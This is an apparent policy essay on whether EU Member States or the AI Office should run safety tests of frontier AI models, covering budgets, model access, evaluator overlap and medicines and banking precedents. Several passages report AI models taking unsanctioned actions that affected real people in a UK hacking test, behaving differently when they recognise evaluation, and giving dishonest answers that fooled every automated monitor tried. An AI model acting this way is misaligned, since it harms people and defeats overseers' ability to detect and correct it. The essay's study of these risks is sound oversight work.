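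Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but in October legal experts doubted that this argument would overcome the AI Act's exemption for research. If the experts are right, a central laboratory with the AI Act's current powers would have had no more right than a national institute to inspect those tests. The Union would first have to extend the law to cover them.

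## Who has the staff, money and access to test

Both conditions of the subsidiarity test depend partly on who can do the testing. National testing is insufficient if national institutes cannot hire good testers, pay for computing power and examine models before release. Union testing is better only if the AI Office can do these things more successfully. Public figures allow a rough comparison of the AI Office, France's institute (INESIA) and Britain's AI Security Institute, which is outside the Union but shows what one European state can build.

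### Staff, budgets and test records

The AI Office's staff numbers come from Virkkunen's reply to an MEP, reported by Agence Europe. The value of the Office's evaluation contracts comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Most of the British figures come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself. INESIA does not seem to have published its staff numbers or budget.

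| | AI Office (EU) | INESIA (France) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit | Apparently unpublished | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Money | €9.08 million in evaluation contracts; safety unit's own budget apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
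| Frontier models tested | No known test before release | No known test before release | More than 30 by December 2025, some before release and some after |
| Access to models | Legal power to demand it since August 2026 | No legal power over developers | No legal power, but developers give it access before release |

The British institute's annual budget is about €75 million, about eight times the total value of the AI Office's evaluation contracts. The extra £120 million comes from a package that also includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

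The count of more than 30 models comes from MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), published two years after Britain created the institute. If the institute spent £66 million in each of those years, the average cost was less than £4.4 million (about €5 million) per model, even if all its research counts as testing. That is half the hypothetical price in the earlier cost-sharing example. At €5 million, Germany would gain from paying for a whole test itself once the test averted about €21 million of harm, instead of €42 million.

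Thorough tests may cost much more than this average. In July 2026 the institute warned that developers and policymakers could underestimate a model's hacking abilities if they spent too little on computing power, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Its testers also needed 40 times longer to get past models' safeguards than they had two years earlier. A poorly funded institute could therefore miss dangerous abilities by running a cheap test, and wrongly reassure 27 governments.

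An institute the size of Britain's would cost about 0.0025% of France's GDP but nearly 0.2% of Latvia's. France and Germany could easily afford one, but Latvia could not reasonably be expected to. The insufficiency condition is therefore met on financial grounds for small states acting alone, but not for the largest ones.

Britain also had a pool of experienced people to recruit from, which money can't buy quickly. The institute's interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Few Member States have a comparable pool, though France probably comes closest.

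### What the AI Office buys in

Most of the AI Office's safety specialists have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but testing is only part of their job. The Office has little more than one safety specialist for each of the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's information requests in August. The trade site Forkast put the Office's total staff at roughly 165 that month but did not report how many of the new staff worked on safety.

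The Office can attract good people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names recruits from Google, Oxford and the British institute. Senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point.

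For much of its technical work the Office relies on contractors. Five of the six contracts in its €9.08 million tender each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattack
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- risks to society more broadly, on which the consultancy behind Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) is working

The weapons contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an American research organisation. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio, another member, had already won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

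Hiring such specialists is sensible, but it weakens the appeal to "centralised Union expertise" in recital 162 of the AI Act, because some of that expertise belongs to private American organisations that France could hire just as easily. The better argument for testing at Union level is that one contract can serve 27 governments.

### France's institute

France launched INESIA on 31 January 2025 by bringing together four existing bodies, according to LNE (2025): the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. LNE alone has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. Its experience with language processing, image recognition and robotics is useful, but testing whether a model will help build a weapon requires different skills.

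INESIA released its first publications on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). Its work covers cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists the institute's plans for 2027, which include improving evaluation methods and developing French expertise in adversarial testing. The second plan suggests that France still has too few people who can break a model's safeguards.

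The closest public figure to a budget for INESIA is the €13.5 million that Inria will spend on a research programme on AI evaluation (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA*, 2026), but INESIA may receive little of this research money. In June the French prime minister promised €655 million for AI, but *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) found no clear sign of it in the 2027 budget bill. Funding INESIA at the British level for a year would take about a ninth of the promised €655 million.

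France and the AI Office each seem able to build a first-class tester, but neither has shown that it has one. Germany's institute is too new to judge. A comparison of proven results alone would favour neither the Union nor the Member States, and under Article 5(3) a tie leaves the task with the Member States.

### Whether lateness shows inability

Supporters of central testing could point to the delays in setting up national authorities mentioned in recital 2 of Regulation 2026/1744. Member States had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, Marcelin counted contact points for eight of the 27 Member States.

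Missing a deadline is weak evidence that a government is unable to do the work. It may be late because its parliament has not passed the necessary law or because two ministries want the same job. The new authorities also supervise finished systems such as recruitment software, so their absence is a poor guide to whether a country could test a frontier model. The same recital also mentions delays in preparing technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The AI Office went 18 months without a head of safety, which would count against the Union if lateness proved inability.

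But delay matters more when the danger may arrive soon. A government that takes more than seven months to name an authority the law requires will probably not build a laboratory voluntarily in time for the next model. If the objective is to keep untested dangerous models off the market, an institute that opens in 2029 is too late for models released in 2027. The 19 late governments matter much less, however, if two or three institutes test for everyone.

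### Who in Europe could examine Mythos

A skilled team can do little testing without access to the model. In spring 2026, European officials urgently wanted to examine Mythos, but Anthropic let only selected organisations use it.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in May, saying it wanted to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. Anthropic had not yet given the Commission access to Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began in August.

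At the end of May, Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, which lets important organisations try Mythos before its wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model.

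ENISA then waited more than three months. The American government restricted foreign access on 12 June, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Anthropic's selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

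ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). Anthropic had not given it to the British institute before release either, so even the best-connected public tester in Europe could not count on access.

No Member State's institute seems to have announced its own access to Mythos, so the Union has a modest advantage over them. But ENISA is a cybersecurity agency with no power to enforce the AI Act against model developers. It also did not test Mythos 5 strictly before release, because selected companies had been using the model since June. If Mythos had shown a dangerous ability that Anthropic's own testers missed, European authorities could have learned of it only after those companies had the model.

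### American control over access

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Regnier replied that such measures must not discriminate against partners. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations first (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)), and both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.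 An October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The French AI and Digital Council saw the June suspension as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the trade site TeckNexus, reports that even before the suspension, Anthropic had told the Commission to seek the American administration's permission for access to Mythos. If that report is right, the AI Office's most important negotiation over a model may be with Washington rather than the developer.

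A US export ban would block a test in Paris as well as one in Brussels, so the risk of a ban is a weak reason to move testing to the EU level. It is a reasonable argument for having the EU negotiate access, because the US government might ignore a complaint from Latvia about access for its institute but would find it somewhat harder to ignore one from a market of 27 countries. So far, though, the EU's size has gained it little. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 in June, while ENISA had to wait until September.

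### Powers, market size and reputation

In May, only OpenAI gave the Commission a new model, although Anthropic faced the same European market and the same prospect of enforcement in August. The companies' policies, differences between the two models or pressure from Washington might explain this, but the Union's legal powers and market size cannot.

Anthropic promised in June to give ENISA access, which came in September, and the American order is an obvious reason for the wait. The Commission's new powers may have helped, since they had begun less than six weeks earlier, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. The Commission can require access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but it does not seem to have used that power for Mythos 5.1, so nobody knows how well it works against a reluctant developer.

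Europe is a valuable market for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has over 300,000 business customers and that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. A threat to remove one of its widely sold models from the European market would therefore be serious. The same threat would be much weaker for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners and which earns comparatively little in Europe.

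Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europeans. The Union imports more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, and the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). European companies that had built a model into their work would bear the cost of its removal and would quickly complain to the Commission.

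Testers have gained the earliest access to models through their reputation. The UK government says its AI Security Institute has helped fix vulnerabilities before release because it works closely with developers. Those relationships may suffer if the institute gains regulatory powers, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, sees it on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

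In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave private evaluators even closer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own employees', comparing them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

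None of these organisations has legal powers or controls access to a market. Their influence comes from staff whose judgement the companies respect and whose approval may be worth having at a time of public alarm. But a company that chooses its evaluators can choose different ones next year, whereas bank examiners can inspect a bank without its invitation.

A public tester would ideally have both METR's reputation and the Commission's legal powers. Teams earn their own reputations, so a good French institute could earn one as well as the AI Office could. The legal powers belong to the Commission, but it can appoint independent experts under Article 92. If INESIA qualified as one, French testers could use the EU's right of access. It is uncertain whether a government institute counts as independent in this sense, but the legislators could easily settle that.

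### Checking what developers report

The signatories of the November open letter to the European Council wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims. They argued that systemic risk had risen sharply in 2026. According to Uuk, their reason was that the latest models, especially Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities. They also expected full enforcement and verification to benefit European companies. Their request implies that the EU's current capacity is too small.

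A claim about computing power is fairly easy to check. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and that the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed on average. The total is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations,

where 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days. The model is therefore more than three times over the AI Act's threshold. A few engineers with access to the company's records could check each of these figures.

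Evaluation results are harder to verify, because a developer may honestly report the results of a weak test. The AI Office would have to repeat part of the test, perhaps with more computing power or a different method of bypassing the safeguards. It could probably do this for a sample of models with its present staff and contractors.

Not every task needs a large testing team, and the Union's position is strongest on those that do not.

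| Task | Insufficiency condition | Better-achievement condition | The Union's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test standard | Holds because no state can bind the others, whatever its expertise | Holds | Actual: the AI Office already oversees the Code of Practice |
| Running the tests | Holds for small states acting alone; not shown for the largest states or for a group that shares results | Not yet shown | Potential |
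| Deciding what follows from the results | Holds for a decision that covers the whole market | Holds | Actual in law since August 2026, but little used |
| Sharing the results | Holds where a state or developer is unwilling to share | Holds for reports the Commission already receives | Partly actual: governments have no general right to see test results |

The Union could turn its potential advantage in running the tests into a real one at little cost. If Member States shared a budget the size of the British institute's, €75 million a year, in proportion to GDP, Latvia would pay about €170,000 a year and France about €12 million. The British institute needed about two years to build its record, and a well-funded AI Office laboratory might do the same by the end of 2028. France could do so too, but would have to pay the whole €75 million itself.

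## One evaluator or several

With €75 million a year, Member States could fund one strong laboratory or several smaller ones. A single laboratory can hire more specialists, buy more computing power and apply what it learns from one model to the next. Smaller laboratories are each weaker, but one may notice what another has missed, although this is less likely if they tend to make the same mistakes.

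### Three small testers against one large one

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one well-funded evaluator detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time, while three smaller ones splitting the same budget each detect it 50% of the time. If the three err independently, all three miss it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so at least one detects it 87.5% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, their combined detection rate stays at 50%.

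Real teams would probably fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the three move together, and assume that they err independently in the rest. The chance that at least one detects the capability is then

0.5*r* + 0.875(1 − *r*) = 0.875 − 0.375*r*.

This equals 80% when *r* is 0.2. The three small evaluators therefore do better than the large one only if they move together in fewer than 20% of cases. If each could detect the capability 60% of the time, the break-even point would rise to about 40%.

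Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee independent errors, because some capabilities are harder to find than others. Suppose half the capabilities are easy to find and half are hard, and three small teams, working separately, each find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team still averages 50%, but together they find 99.9% of the easy capabilities and only 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall.

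### False alarms

If any evaluator can veto a release, each extra one also raises the chance of stopping a safe model by mistake. Three independent evaluators, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would wrongly stop 14.3% of safe models (1 − 0.95³).

Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. On average, three independent evaluators, each with a veto, would catch 8.75 of them, while the large evaluator would catch 8. But the three would also stop 12.8 safe models instead of 4.5, or about 11 more safe models for each additional dangerous one caught. Most people would accept this if the danger were an engineered pathogen, but few would if it were a small increase in online fraud.

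A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also removes the benefit of having three teams.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught if errors are independent | Dangerous models caught if blind spots overlap fully | Safe models stopped if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large evaluator | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Three small ones, any can veto | 87.5% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Three small ones, majority decides | 50% | 50% | 0.7% |
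| One large and one small, either can veto | 90% | 80% | 9.8% |

The last arrangement costs a third more than the others if a small team costs a third as much as the large one, but it always catches at least as many dangerous models as the large evaluator alone. A warning from one team could also trigger a further test instead of a veto, so a false alarm would usually delay the release by days rather than prevent it.

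### What happens when two bodies test the same model

Nobody seems to have published how often competent evaluators disagree when they test the same frontier models for the same dangerous ability, so *r* is unknown.

The international network of institutes ran its joint exercises to improve methods, so they did not supply the figure. In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led those on cybersecurity, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The nine participants followed two designs, so a flaw in one design could mislead every team that used it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore records separately who designed each of the network's tests and who ran the models. It found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

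Two outside bodies examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with the internet access that led to the July accident. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

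These results don't conflict, since METR measured research ability and the British institute measured hacking skill. They support the claim that two teams can test for more than one team can, but they are weaker evidence that two teams would agree. The British figures also support larger budgets. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of producing such behaviour, a team that could afford only three runs would have missed it about half the time, and a team that could afford ten would have missed it about 10% of the time. Two institutes might therefore disagree only because one had less money.

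Evaluators might also disagree because they measure differently. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who studied how often attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. They found that differences in reported success rates often come from measurement choices rather than the quality of the attacks. The problem is worse for long, realistic tasks, where *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that groups running nominally similar tests can get results that aren't comparable. A government that received two conflicting reports would need to know how each team had tested the model before it could learn anything from the conflict.

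### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

There is better evidence on how an outside evaluator's judgement compares with a developer's. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR reviewed parts of them three times in 2026.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since.

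The October review dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

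In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR thus agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all three times. A regulator that asked only whether the risk was low would have gained little from a second opinion. Knowing why the risk is low is more useful. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, the next one may not be safe, and a regulator that knows this can ask for better safeguards in time.

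Agreement of this kind is also weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for a wider study in the autumn. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another institute might interpret the same evidence differently, but it would need the same access.

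A second evaluator can also lead a developer to recheck its own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which illustrates how one supplier's error can affect several models.

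### Blind spots that evaluators share

Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Different kinds of evaluators report this problem. Britain's institute found no sabotage of safety research by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) cautions that the models' awareness of evaluation complicates the result and that the tests might miss a real tendency towards sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI found that this awareness affects how models behave.

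A model that misleads one team in this way will probably mislead others that use similar tests, so three reassuring reports may provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, in an experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, which the NeurIPS paper also cites, frontier models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automated monitor of that type the researchers tried. A developer that used all the monitors together would have been no safer.

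Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators who examine only the finished model will miss these risks, and so will a second team that arrives in the same final weeks before deployment.

Separate teams may also rely on the same information. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. If the AI Office and INESIA had relied on the same scores, any error in them would have affected all three assessments.

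Evaluators also rely on the same experts, because few people know how to test models for biological weapons risks. SecureBio, which works for both the AI Office and the American government, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This probably improves the tests at all three, but if SecureBio overlooked a way to misuse a model, all three might overlook it.

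Evaluators can also come from the same social circle. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Those ties do not prove that METR's judgements are biased, and people who know how laboratories work may make better testers. Still, Anthropic's requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company concerns their independence from the developer, so evaluators can meet it and still think alike.

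This makes it doubtful that three small institutes with similar methods would move together in fewer than 20% of cases. If they move together at least that often, one strong laboratory would be the better choice on the invented detection rates. A second team adds most if it differs from the first in its methods, sources of information and staff.

### What repeated testing costs

METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Three teams that each needed as long would take six weeks if they worked one after another, and 27 teams would take 54 weeks. The developer would probably have released several newer models by then. Teams can work at the same time, but the developer then has to support all of them during its busiest weeks. Shorter tests are not an obvious solution, because METR wrote after testing Mythos 5 that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and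 more information from the developer.

Evaluators who work inside a company need much more. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and workspace. It must also approve each member of the team. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common arrangements for all four assessors, including a secure environment on the company's premises and rules on conflicts of interest.

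Testing on the company's premises reduces the risk that someone steals a model's weights from a tester, but each visiting team still adds people with access to confidential information. Testing elsewhere also creates risks, as the British institute's accident showed. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Developers could avoid some of this burden if every evaluator used the same facilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides outside testers' needs into access to the model, information about it and time, and proposes standard access levels that match the EU Code of Practice. It also calls for tools that make access cheaper and more secure. If a developer built one secure environment for European testers, a second team could use it at little extra cost and start on the same day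 as the first, so adding that team need not delay the release further.

### Pooled money and separate teams

The better-achievement condition depends partly on scale, which helps with testing. A larger budget buys more test runs, and an evaluator that sees several companies can compare them. METR did this in a pilot exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A national institute that tested only the models assigned to it might never see more than one developer's work.

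But the advantages of scale come from shared money, shared access and a view of the whole market, and the Union could provide all of these while funding more than one team. The calculation favours a strong laboratory with a smaller second team over either a single laboratory or three weak ones. Giving one Union laboratory a monopoly would therefore be harder to justify under the better-achievement condition than funding two teams.

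Both teams could belong to the Union, with the AI Office running one and hiring a contractor as the other, so the case for a second opinion is not automatically a case for national testing. A national institute is still a good candidate, because its staff have a different employer and may be able to use classified knowledge that a Union team lacks. If France can supply a competent second team, the words "in so far as" suggest that the Union should leave that work to France. The EU already uses two national assessment teams for medicines.

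An overly detailed common test standard could undermine this arrangement. Governments can compare results more easily when every institute uses the same questions and scoring method, but the institutes will also make the same mistakes. The standard could instead specify which abilities testers must examine, the minimum number of runs and the form of the report, and let the second team choose its own methods.

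The AI Office could measure how much a second team adds before paying for one permanently. It could commission a set of models, train some of them to have a hidden, harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, and ask several institutes to identify which ones. It could then make a first estimate of *r* by counting how often the institutes missed the same models, and use the models without the hidden ability to measure each team's false alarm rate.

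## How the EU divided the work for medicines, banks and genetically modified crops

The EU sets common rules for medicines, banks and genetically modified crops, but leaves a different task to the Member States in each field. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU needs the Commission's permission, but scientists at two national agencies assess the drug. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. An EU agency assesses the risks of genetically modified crops, and each Member State can then forbid its farmers to grow them.

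### Mutual recognition of medicines

Under a 1965 directive, a company could sell a branded medicine in a Member State only if that state's authority had approved it. In 1975 the Council adopted common standards for the tests that companies run on their medicines, so that national authorities would judge the same kind of evidence by the same criteria. According to the preamble to these standards, reprinted in the Commission of the European Communities' *The Rules Governing Medicaments in the European Community* (1978), authorities had to consider tests that met the standards, wherever experts had carried them out. Supporters of national testing under common rules want a similar system for frontier models.

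A second directive of 1975 created a committee of national and Commission representatives so that companies could avoid a full review in every country. A company with an authorisation in one Member State could apply through the committee to extend it to at least five others. The committee could give an opinion on whether the medicine met the common conditions, but each state made its own decision. In 1983 the Council lowered the minimum to two other states, and the arrangement became known as the multi-state procedure.

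The procedure worked badly because national authorities almost routinely objected to one another's assessments, so a company that had satisfied one authority usually had to argue its case again. Authorities may have distrusted colleagues they hardly knew, or disagreed about which side effects were acceptable, so the objections do not prove that the first assessments were poor. An authority also lost little by objecting, because the committee's opinions were not binding.

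This is probably the best historical evidence against relying on mutual recognition for frontier models. Governments did not trust one another's work even though they had common test standards and a committee to settle differences. Mutual recognition of medicines continues, however. One country's agency now does the main assessment, the others can object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health, and an unresolved dispute can end in a binding Commission decision. According to *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, these nationally led routes handle more applications than the central one. But many of those applications are for copies of well-known medicines, whereas every frontier model is new.

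### Why new medicines moved to the centre

The Council created a central authorisation procedure in 1993, at first mainly for biotechnology medicines. It began operating in 1995, together with what is now the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Broich and Löbker (2025) explain in *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence* that some Member States lacked the expertise to assess such complex products. Without a common procedure, inadequate or slow assessment might have kept an innovative medicine from reaching patients.

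Broich and Löbker work for Germany's medicines regulator, which takes part in the system, and they do not discuss subsidiarity. Their first point would support the insufficiency condition for states without enough experts, and the pooling of expertise would support the better-achievement condition. But the Council adopted the regulation in July 1993, more than three months before the Maastricht Treaty's general subsidiarity rule came into force. The medicines case is therefore a precedent for dividing the work this way, but not for applying Article 5(3) to that division.

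### How the EU approves a new medicine today

The central procedure is compulsory for all biological medicines, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances for cancer, HIV, diabetes and several other conditions. It works as follows:

1. The company carries out its own laboratory studies and clinical trials and sends one application to the EMA.
2. The EMA's committee for human medicines, whose members come from the national agencies, appoints one member as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur. It chooses them for their expertise and their experience with similar products.
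3. The national agencies behind these two members prepare the detailed assessment.
4. Other national agencies review the evidence and the rapporteurs' work. The Dutch agency, for example, does its own evaluation even when it is not a rapporteur, according to *Assessing the credibility of a drug’s effects*.
5. The committee can ask the company for more information. It can also ask an official or nationally designated laboratory to check that the manufacturer's quality controls are satisfactory.
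6. The committee adopts an opinion, by consensus if possible and otherwise by an absolute majority of its members. The public report records any dissent.
7. The Commission makes the final decision, which is valid throughout the Union.

The committee has up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, and the Commission then has 67 days, according to EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, a guide for patients. With the pauses, an assessment takes about a year.

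The Commission thus makes a binding decision for the whole Union without employing the scientists who assess the medicine. The EMA's own staff mostly coordinate the work and support the committees. *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations* describes the authorisation as centralised and the scientific assessment as decentralised, because the EMA relies on a network of 4,500 experts across the Union. This is strong evidence that a central authority can trust testers it does not employ. For a frontier model, the AI Office could similarly appoint France's institute as rapporteur and Germany's as co-rapporteur, and the Commission could decide based on their reports.

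One weakness of the comparison is that the EMA could borrow thousands of experts from national agencies, which had already been approving medicines for decades. By contrast, few Member States have anyone who can test a frontier model, so the AI Office might have only two or three institutes to choose from, and at first perhaps only one.

Medicines assessors also work mainly from the company's trial data. They can ask for more data, but they do not repeat the trials. Testers of frontier AI models often have to attack the model directly, and a weak team may find nothing. The medicines procedure is therefore a better precedent for checking developers' reports than for hands-on testing.

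The third weakness is speed. The legal time limits for a medicine add up to 277 days, whereas METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. A system that lets 27 agencies comment on each assessment would have to be much faster to be useful before a model's release.

Member States still decide whether their health systems will pay for an approved medicine. According to *Disparities in access to systemic therapies for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma*, companies often launch in Germany first, because its insurers pay automatically after approval, while patients in Spain and Italy can wait through long negotiations. Since January 2025, the EU has been centralising more of the scientific work by introducing joint assessments of how well new medicines work compared with existing treatments. Governments must consider these assessments but still set prices and judge value for money themselves.

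### Banks and the failure of coordination

EU governments centralised much of bank supervision after cooperation between national supervisors failed in the financial crisis. The preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* concludes that "mere coordination is not enough", particularly with a single currency. A failing bank could damage its home country's public finances, and doubts about a country's debts could weaken its banks.

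In June 2012, euro area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could put money directly into troubled banks once a single supervisor was established. Tröger (2017), in *How Not To Do Banking Law in the 21st Century*, considers this shared funding the main justification for central supervision. If other countries help pay for a bank's rescue, its national supervisor has less reason to prevent it from failing, so whoever pays should also supervise. Frontier AI has no common rescue fund, so this justification does not apply to it.

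The institutions said little about subsidiarity. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation conferring specific tasks* (2012) argues the point in two sentences. One restates the treaty conditions, and the other says that recent events had proved the need for European supervision. The Commission also explained that the leaders' timetable had left no time for a formal impact assessment.

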